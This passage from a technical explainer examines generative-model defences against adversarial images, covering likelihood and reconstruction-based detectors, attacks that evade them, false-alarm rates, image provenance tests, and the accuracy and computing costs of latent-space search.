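Foreign data can score a higher likelihood than the training data because they vary less. In 3,072 dimensions, a draw from a standard normal distribution almost always has a squared length close to 3,072. The density is highest at the origin, where the log-density is about 1,536 higher than at a typical draw. Foreign data clustered near the origin will therefore score higher than training data drawn from the distribution, even though such draws almost never land there.

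This weakens the case for using ABS beyond digits, since its scores are likelihood bounds from VAEs. If a VAE trained on clothing assigns higher likelihood to digits than to clothing, a clothing version of ABS might accept a digit with confidence.

In 2020, Xiao and co-authors proposed a remedy called likelihood regret. It measures how much a VAE's likelihood for one input improves when the encoder's side of the model is refitted to that input alone. Suppose a familiar image has a log-likelihood of −1,000, and refitting raises it to −995. A foreign image starts at −800 and rises to −700. The foreign image has the higher likelihood, so a likelihood threshold would rank it as more familiar. But its regret is 100, compared with 5 for the familiar image, which correctly marks it as the more suspicious of the two. The refitting is close to a latent-code search, so the score in effect measures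 how far the search improves on the encoder's first guess.

Like a likelihood, reconstruction error can favour simple foreign images. A photograph of a clear sky, for example, contains little detail to get wrong. *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (Zhao, Kerner and colleagues, 2026) notes that simple natural images have low reconstruction errors even under a model that didn't produce them.

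### Attackers who aim at the detector

An attacker who knows about the rejection rule has to both fool the classifier and keep the score low. In 2017, Jalal and colleagues described how to attack their own system by finding an input that is close to both the original and the generator's range, but whose projection gets a different label.

The threshold does not stop adversarial examples inside the generator's range, like those that Athalye and colleagues found. With a perfect search, such an image has zero reconstruction error, while almost any real digit has more.

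The attacker can also change the pixels directly. As with classification by reconstruction, this doesn't require differentiating the search, because moving the input towards its own reconstruction lowers the score. For example, if the threshold is 2.5, an altered image at distance 3 from its reconstruction is rejected. Moving it a fifth of the way to the reconstruction reduces the distance to 2.4 or less, so it passes. The attacker then checks whether the classifier still gets it wrong, adjusts the perturbation if not, and repeats.

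Schott and colleagues list MagNet, which also rejects inputs by their distance from ordinary images, among the defences that later tests found ineffective.

Tramèr showed in 2021 that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification, whatever score the detector uses. The proof turns a detector into a classifier. Suppose a system labels a clean image x correctly, and either correctly labels or rejects every input within distance ε of x. An attacker changes x by at most ε/2, giving x′. The new classifier searches all the inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system accepts, and returns the system's label for that input.

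At least one input on the list will be accepted, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′. Every input on the list is within ε of x, so any accepted input has the correct label. The new classifier is therefore robust up to ε/2.

Checking all those inputs is infeasible, so the result doesn't provide a usable classifier, but it does help in judging claims about detectors. If a detector catches all attacks up to length 3, then a classifier robust to attacks up to length 1.5 exists, at least in principle. If a paper reports detection at distances far beyond twice what robust classifiers have managed, the more likely explanation is that its attacks were too weak.

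### How many alarms are real

If attacks are rare, a detector can be of little use even when nobody tries to evade it. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of hostile inputs, raises false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary ones, and one input in a thousand is hostile. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are hostile, and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 produce 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9 per cent, are real.

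In general, if a share π of inputs is hostile, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of real alarms is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 5 per cent to just under 0.1 per cent. A defender would need a large validation set to choose a threshold this strict, because even with 10,000 clean images, only about ten would score above it.

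Published tests rarely show how many alarms would be false if suspicious inputs were rare, because the tests contain so many suspicious inputs. Samangouei and colleagues paired each clean image with an attacked one. Schlegl and colleagues report that 88 per cent of AnoGAN's alarms were correct, but their figures imply that about half of the test patches were abnormal. If only one patch in a thousand were abnormal, about 0.7 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

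How much this matters depends on how much trouble an alarm causes. A system that reads handwritten forms could send one form in twenty to a clerk, but rejecting one road sign in twenty would be a much bigger problem for a self-driving car.

### A close match as evidence of origin

Recent work also looks for low reconstruction error, because an image that a generator can reproduce almost perfectly may have come from that generator. This could help trace fake photographs to the model that made them, even without a watermark.

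Two earlier methods apply this idea to diffusion models. LatentTracer (2024) searches the latent space of the model's decoder for the closest match to an image. AEDR (2025) reconstructs the image twice and compares the errors. Zhao and colleagues tested both on five autoregressive image generators, which build a picture from a sequence of tokens, and on one diffusion model that also uses tokens. Each token stands for an entry in a fixed list of vectors, the codebook.

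For each model, the test used 1,000 images it had generated and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the threshold set so that 1 per cent of the photographs were misclassified as generated. The table gives the percentage of generated images that each method recognised at that threshold.

| Model | Plain reconstruction error | LatentTracer | AEDR | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen | 33.6 | 93.5 | 50.9 | 100.0 |
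| RAR | 3.8 | 6.0 | 29.5 | 100.0 |
| Taming | 27.5 | 73.0 | 80.4 | 100.0 |
| VAR | 1.4 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 100.0 |
| Infinity | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 99.4 |
| VQ-Diffusion (diffusion model) | 17.2 | 97.7 | 89.7 | 100.0 |

Plain reconstruction error did badly on every model, and simple photographs are part of the reason. Zhao and colleagues adapted AEDR's correction for them. If Rec(x) is the reconstruction of x, the corrected score is

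‖Rec(x) − x‖ / ‖Rec(Rec(x)) − Rec(x)‖.

The second reconstruction shows how hard the image is to copy once the model has produced a version of it. Suppose a photograph of the sky has a first error of 2 and a second of 0.5, while a crowded generated scene has errors of 3 and 2.9. Judged by the first error alone, the sky would be mistaken for the model's own work. Dividing the first error by the second gives ratios of 4 and 1.03, and the lower ratio correctly identifies the scene as generated. This correction raised the share of RAR's images that the test recognised from 22.6 to 98.2 per cent, but detection stayed at or near zero for Infinity.

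Their other score uses a network trained to invert the decoder. The network recovers the vectors behind an image, and the score is the distance from those vectors to the nearest codebook entries. This distance should be smaller for the model's own images than for photographs. VAR adds up entries at several scales, so choosing the nearest entry one scale at a time recognised only 0.4 per cent of its images. A gradient search over all the scales together raised that to 95.0 per cent.

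The results in the last column use the best score or combination for each model, so they may be slightly too high. The lowest figure in the wider tests was 85.6 per cent, for Infinity against photographs from another collection, LAION. The method also worked fairly well on edited images. With extra training on such images, it still recognised between 80.5 and 99.2 per cent of RAR's images after changes such as blurring, compression and resizing. Changes designed to defeat the test are much harder to withstand than these ordinary edits.

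Origin testing suggests a partial defense against adversarial examples inside the generator's range. Real digits never match the generator's output perfectly, so a defender could also treat an unusually low reconstruction error as suspicious. But the attacker could add random noise of length about 2, which would raise the error to a level typical of real digits and probably leave the classifier's mistake unchanged.

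## What does the method cost in accuracy and computing time?

A defence has to process every image, including the great majority that nobody has altered. Latent-space search mislabels some images that an ordinary network gets right, and it takes thousands of times as much computation.

### Accuracy on unaltered images

The table compares accuracy with no attack. Wang and colleagues reported the per-class GAN and VAE results and the nearest-neighbour figure. Schott and colleagues tested Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), the PGD-trained network and the first ordinary network. The conditional GAN result is from Alirezaei and Tasdizen. The projection figures are for Defense-GAN with 200 steps, 10 starts and a classifier trained on original images.

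| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | not given |
| Analysis by Synthesis | 99.0% | not given |
| PGD-trained network | 98.8% | not given |
| One VAE per class, encoder only | 98.35% | not given |
| One GAN per class, search | 97.81% | not given |
| Conditional GAN, search | 97.50% | 84.48% |
| Projection, then a classifier | 97.12% | 83.73% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.91% | not given |
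| Four ordinary networks from the Defense-GAN tests | 96.2–99.7% | 74.7–93.5% |

These are separate experiments, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The larger gaps do matter, because both GAN methods make more than twice as many mistakes as the ordinary network. On the 10,000 test digits, the ordinary network makes about 90 mistakes, the per-class GANs 219 and the conditional GAN 250. Nearest neighbour, which uses no neural network, makes 309.

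ABS makes only about 100 errors, so classifying digits by reconstruction doesn't have to reduce accuracy. The comparison slightly favours ABS, because Schott and colleagues adjusted the length of the latent code until accuracy on the test set reached 99 per cent. On images of clothing, the conditional GAN's accuracy is nine percentage points lower than the best ordinary network's.

If a defender uses the generators only to reject inputs and labels the rest with an ordinary network, the accepted images are classified as accurately as that network would classify them on its own.

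### Where the errors come from

Sometimes the generator for the right class can't reproduce the input. Wang and colleagues show an unusual handwritten 6 that their GAN and VAE systems mislabelled, each as a different wrong digit. Both reconstructions copied the slant of the 6 but not its shape. The 6's confidence score was in the lowest 5.48 per cent for the GANs and the lowest 7.07 per cent for the VAEs, so a fairly strict rejection threshold would have caught the mistake in both systems.

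A failed search can produce the same result even when the generator could have produced the image. Samangouei and colleagues increased the number of search steps from 200 to 1,600 while keeping the generator, the classifier and the 10 starting points the same. Accuracy rose from 97.12 to 99.67 per cent on digits and from 83.73 to 91.25 per cent on clothing, so the short search had caused nearly all of the errors on digits and about half of those on clothing. But a longer search also copies more of an attacker's perturbation.

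A reconstruction can also lose the details that separate similar classes, such as the buttons that distinguish a shirt from a pullover. Training the classifier on reconstructions can't recover those details, but it can help when the reconstructions merely look unfamiliar. At 200 steps, a classifier trained on reconstructions scored 91.45 per cent on clothing, almost eight points more than the one trained on originals. Much of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from this unfamiliarity, although some of the clothing results in these tests are suspiciously high.

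Finally, pixel distance doesn't measure similarity in meaning. Suppose a digit has a vertical stroke two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving the stroke two pixels sideways changes 80 pixels, 40 where it was and 40 where it is now, so the squared distance is 80. Turning a 3 into an 8 might take two new strokes of 10 pixels each, for a squared distance of only 20. A 3 can therefore be closer to an 8 than to a slightly shifted copy of itself.

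A good generator partly solves this by shifting the strokes in its output to match the input, but only for kinds of variation it has learned. Photographs vary in many more ways than digits.

### Why digits flatter the method

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019), Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues compared generative classifiers on digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They used flow models, which need no search, and gave each class its own normal distribution over codes.

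| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 96.9% | 56.8% |
| Likelihood and a classification loss | 99.0% | 83.2% |
| The same, with part of the code reserved for the label | 99.3% | 84.0% |

When trained on likelihood alone, the model was 40 percentage points less accurate on photographs than on digits. Its 56.8 per cent accuracy on photographs is close to ABS's 54 per cent, although ABS uses different generators and searches for its latent codes. This suggests that the difficulty with photographs isn't specific to the search. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), which compared image classifiers, tested ABS on digits but replaced it with a hybrid model on CIFAR-10, citing ABS's reported failure to scale.

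Part of the explanation is how little the label contributes to the training loss. For an image x with label y, the loss is

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x).

The first term measures how well the model predicts the image, and the second how well it predicts the label. At the 3.47 bits per colour value that Fetaya and colleagues report, the first term is about 10,700 bits for a CIFAR-10 image. The second is only log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for a model that ignores the label and gives all ten classes equal probability. Training can therefore reduce the loss far more by improving predictions of the background than by learning to tell cats from dogs.

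The same imbalance exists in MNIST, but it does less harm there. Once you know that an image shows a 3, you can predict most of its pixels from the average 3, so learning to draw the digit is almost the same task as learning its class. But knowing that a photograph shows a cat doesn't help you much to predict where the cat is, how it is sitting or what is behind it.

Fetaya and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits stayed the same, so telling them apart should have been as easy as before. With a classification loss, the model still reached 98 per cent accuracy, but it now predicted the images less well than it predicted CIFAR-10 (4.58 bits per pixel value, compared with 3.53). Blurring the backgrounds made the images easier to predict again.

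They also blended pairs of real images from different classes. A good model should assign a blend of a cat and a lorry a lower likelihood than either original. With plain digits, the likelihood did drop in the middle, and only 0.5 per cent of the 1,487 pairs stayed above the rejection threshold throughout the blend. On CIFAR-10, all 1,179 pairs stayed above it, and the blends were on average slightly more likely than the real photographs. The digits with photographic backgrounds gave similar results to CIFAR-10, so adding the backgrounds was enough to cause the failure.

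Backgrounds should cause similar trouble for a latent-code search without a classification loss. Suppose the input is a 5 on a photograph of grass. The generator of 5s matches the digit with a squared error of 4, and the generator of 8s with an error of 12. But the searches also leave errors on the grass, which happen to be 68 for the generator of 5s and 55 for the generator of 8s. The totals are 72 and 67, so the system classifies the input as an 8. It would have classified the digit as a 5 on a black background, which both generators can reproduce almost perfectly.

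### What larger generators leave out

Larger GANs that produce convincing photographs may still be unable to reproduce a particular one. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) compared how much of the picture each kind of object filled in 10,000 generated scenes and 10,000 real ones. They measured this with a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object.

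A generator trained on photographs of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. Among generators trained on bedrooms, an older Wasserstein GAN produced too few beds, curtains and cushions. The newer StyleGAN produced those about as often as it should, but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

Bau and colleagues summarised each generator's departure from the real scenes in one number,

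‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_gΣ_t)^½).

μ is the average area of each kind of object, and Σ measures how those areas vary together. The subscripts g and t refer to generated and training images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The bedroom scores were 428.4 for the Wasserstein GAN, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, where zero would be a perfect match. By this measure, generators were improving quickly.

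Bau and colleagues had to invert the generator to see what happens to a single photograph. They found this much harder for a Progressive GAN with 15 layers than it had been for the five-layer generators in earlier work, because searches over the latent code quickly got stuck in local minima. They searched over the output of the early layers instead. The later layers can produce everything the whole generator can, and more, so if they can't produce an object, neither can the whole generator.

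The reconstructions left some objects out entirely, rather than blurring or distorting them. A large figure in front of a church disappeared, and the church remained. This doesn't fully prove that the generator can't draw the figure, because the search started from an encoder's guess and included a penalty for moving far from it. But the counts from thousands of generated scenes, which involve no search, also suggest that it can't. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, still describes GANs as tending to omit some kinds of object entirely.

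How much a projection defence harms accuracy by removing objects from an image depends on what the classifier has to detect. Removing a passer-by does no harm when the classifier is identifying churches. When it is detecting people, however, it receives a realistic image with the person missing, so even an accurate classifier would give the wrong answer. A rejection threshold might catch the removal of a large figure, but removing a distant pedestrian would barely change the reconstruction error because the pedestrian fills so few pixels.

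Bau and colleagues didn't classify their reconstructions, so their results don't show how many correct labels a defence would lose. Lin and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, where a classifier was only 66 per cent accurate on their best reconstructions of unaltered images.

### Counting the search steps

Classification by reconstruction runs a separate search for every class, so the number of gradient steps per image is

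classes × restarts × steps per restart.

With the conditional GAN's settings of 10 restarts and 200 steps per restart, classifying one input among ten classes takes 20,000 steps. With a thousand classes, as in the usual version of ImageNet, it would take two million. A projection defence with the same settings takes 2,000 steps regardless of the number of classes, because it runs only one search and an ordinary network then classifies the result. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the generator, while an ordinary classifier needs only one forward pass per input.

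Alirezaei and Tasdizen acknowledge that the growing amount of computation is a drawback of their method. Systems that recognise an object by fitting a three-dimensional model to the photograph have the same problem. According to *Robust 3D-aware Object Classification via Discriminative Render-and-Compare* (2023), they need much more computation than an ordinary network because they search for the object's pose once for every class.

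ABS uses 8,000 random codes and 50 gradient steps per class, so classifying an image as one of ten digits takes 80,000 forward passes but only 500 gradient steps. If the random codes stay the same for every input, the defender can generate the 80,000 images once and store them. They contain about 63 million pixel values, which fit easily in a computer's memory. For a thousand classes of photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, the same approach would require storing eight million images, or more than a trillion values.

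A defender could save computation by dropping unpromising classes early. With a thousand classes and 10 restarts per class, the first 20 steps of every search add up to 200,000 steps. Continuing with only the best 100 classes for the other 180 steps adds 180,000, for a total of 380,000 instead of two million. But the reconstructions are still poor after 20 steps, so the right class may be among those dropped. Using an ordinary classifier to choose the shortlist would take even less computation, but an attacker could then succeed by fooling that classifier into leaving out the right class.

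The computing time also makes these systems hard to test. An attack with 40 steps that repeats the full ten-class search at each step needs 800,000 generator steps for one image, or eight billion for the MNIST test set. Researchers may therefore test fewer images or use weaker attacks, which can make a slow defence look more robust than it is.

### Measured times

The waiting time is shorter than the step count suggests, because a graphics processor can run the restarts in parallel, although the steps within each restart must run in order. The table gives the average number of seconds per image that Samangouei and colleagues measured for Defense-GAN on small greyscale images, using one Nvidia GTX Titan X.

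| Starts | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.137 | 0.273 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.170 | 0.338 | 0.675 |
| 20 | 0.105 | 0.209 | 0.414 | 0.825 |

Doubling the number of steps doubles the computing time, but going from one start to ten increases it by only about a quarter. The usual setting of 10 starts and 200 steps takes 0.675 seconds. At the same rate, the 1,600 steps that gave the best accuracy on clean digits would take about 5.4 seconds.

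Samangouei and colleagues consider these times acceptable for most applications. That seems reasonable for a system that reads a few forms a minute. But a camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 0.033 seconds per frame, about a twentieth of what the usual setting needs. A newer processor would be faster, but realistic photographs need a much larger generator.

These measurements give a rough estimate of how long classification by reconstruction would take. Going from 10 to 20 starts added 0.15 seconds, or 0.015 seconds per extra search. At that rate, ten classes with 10 starts each would require 100 searches and take about two seconds per image. A thousand classes would take about two and a half minutes per image, even with a small generator for digit images.

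### The cost of using a diffusion model

A diffusion classifier avoids the gradient search but still has to check each class separately. The 2023 ImageNet test used 250 network evaluations per label, or 250,000 for a thousand labels. Each evaluation is only a forward pass, but the network is much larger than a digit generator.

Dropping unlikely labels early also reduces the computation. Trying all thousand labels with 25 evaluations each, then giving the best 50 another 225, takes 36,250 evaluations, about 15 per cent of the 250,000 needed to test every label fully. Using the same random noise for every label makes the comparison more reliable, because an unusually difficult draw then raises all the errors together. A network specially trained to estimate the noise for all the labels in one pass, with a separate output for each, would need only 250 evaluations in total.

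Purification with a diffusion model takes less computing time, which doesn't depend on the number of classes. With 100 denoising steps, typical for CIFAR-10, it takes 100 network evaluations before the classifier runs. A majority vote over ten purified copies raises that to 1,000.

### Paying during training instead

Adversarial training adds computation only during training. If each training example takes ten attack steps to make, training needs roughly 11 times as much computation as usual. Classifying an image afterward takes a single forward pass, as in an ordinary network.

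If a training set has 60,000 images and training goes through it 100 times, ten attack steps per image on each pass add 60 million gradient steps. A projection defence with 2,000 steps per image would reach that number after 30,000 images, and ten-class reconstruction after only 3,000. This comparison assumes that a step takes the same time in both networks, and it leaves out the time needed to train the generator. A search could still take less computing time for a system that processes very few images, and it could also suit a defender who can't retrain the classifier.

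Latent-space search and adversarial training both lose little clean accuracy on digits. On photographs, adversarial training is far more accurate. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Chen and colleagues' 2023 comparison was more accurate under attack than ABS had been on unaltered images.

Alirezaei and Tasdizen suggest combining their method with adversarial training in future work. If each attack step needed a full ten-class search, making one training example with ten attack steps would take 200,000 generator steps, and one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images would take 12 billion.
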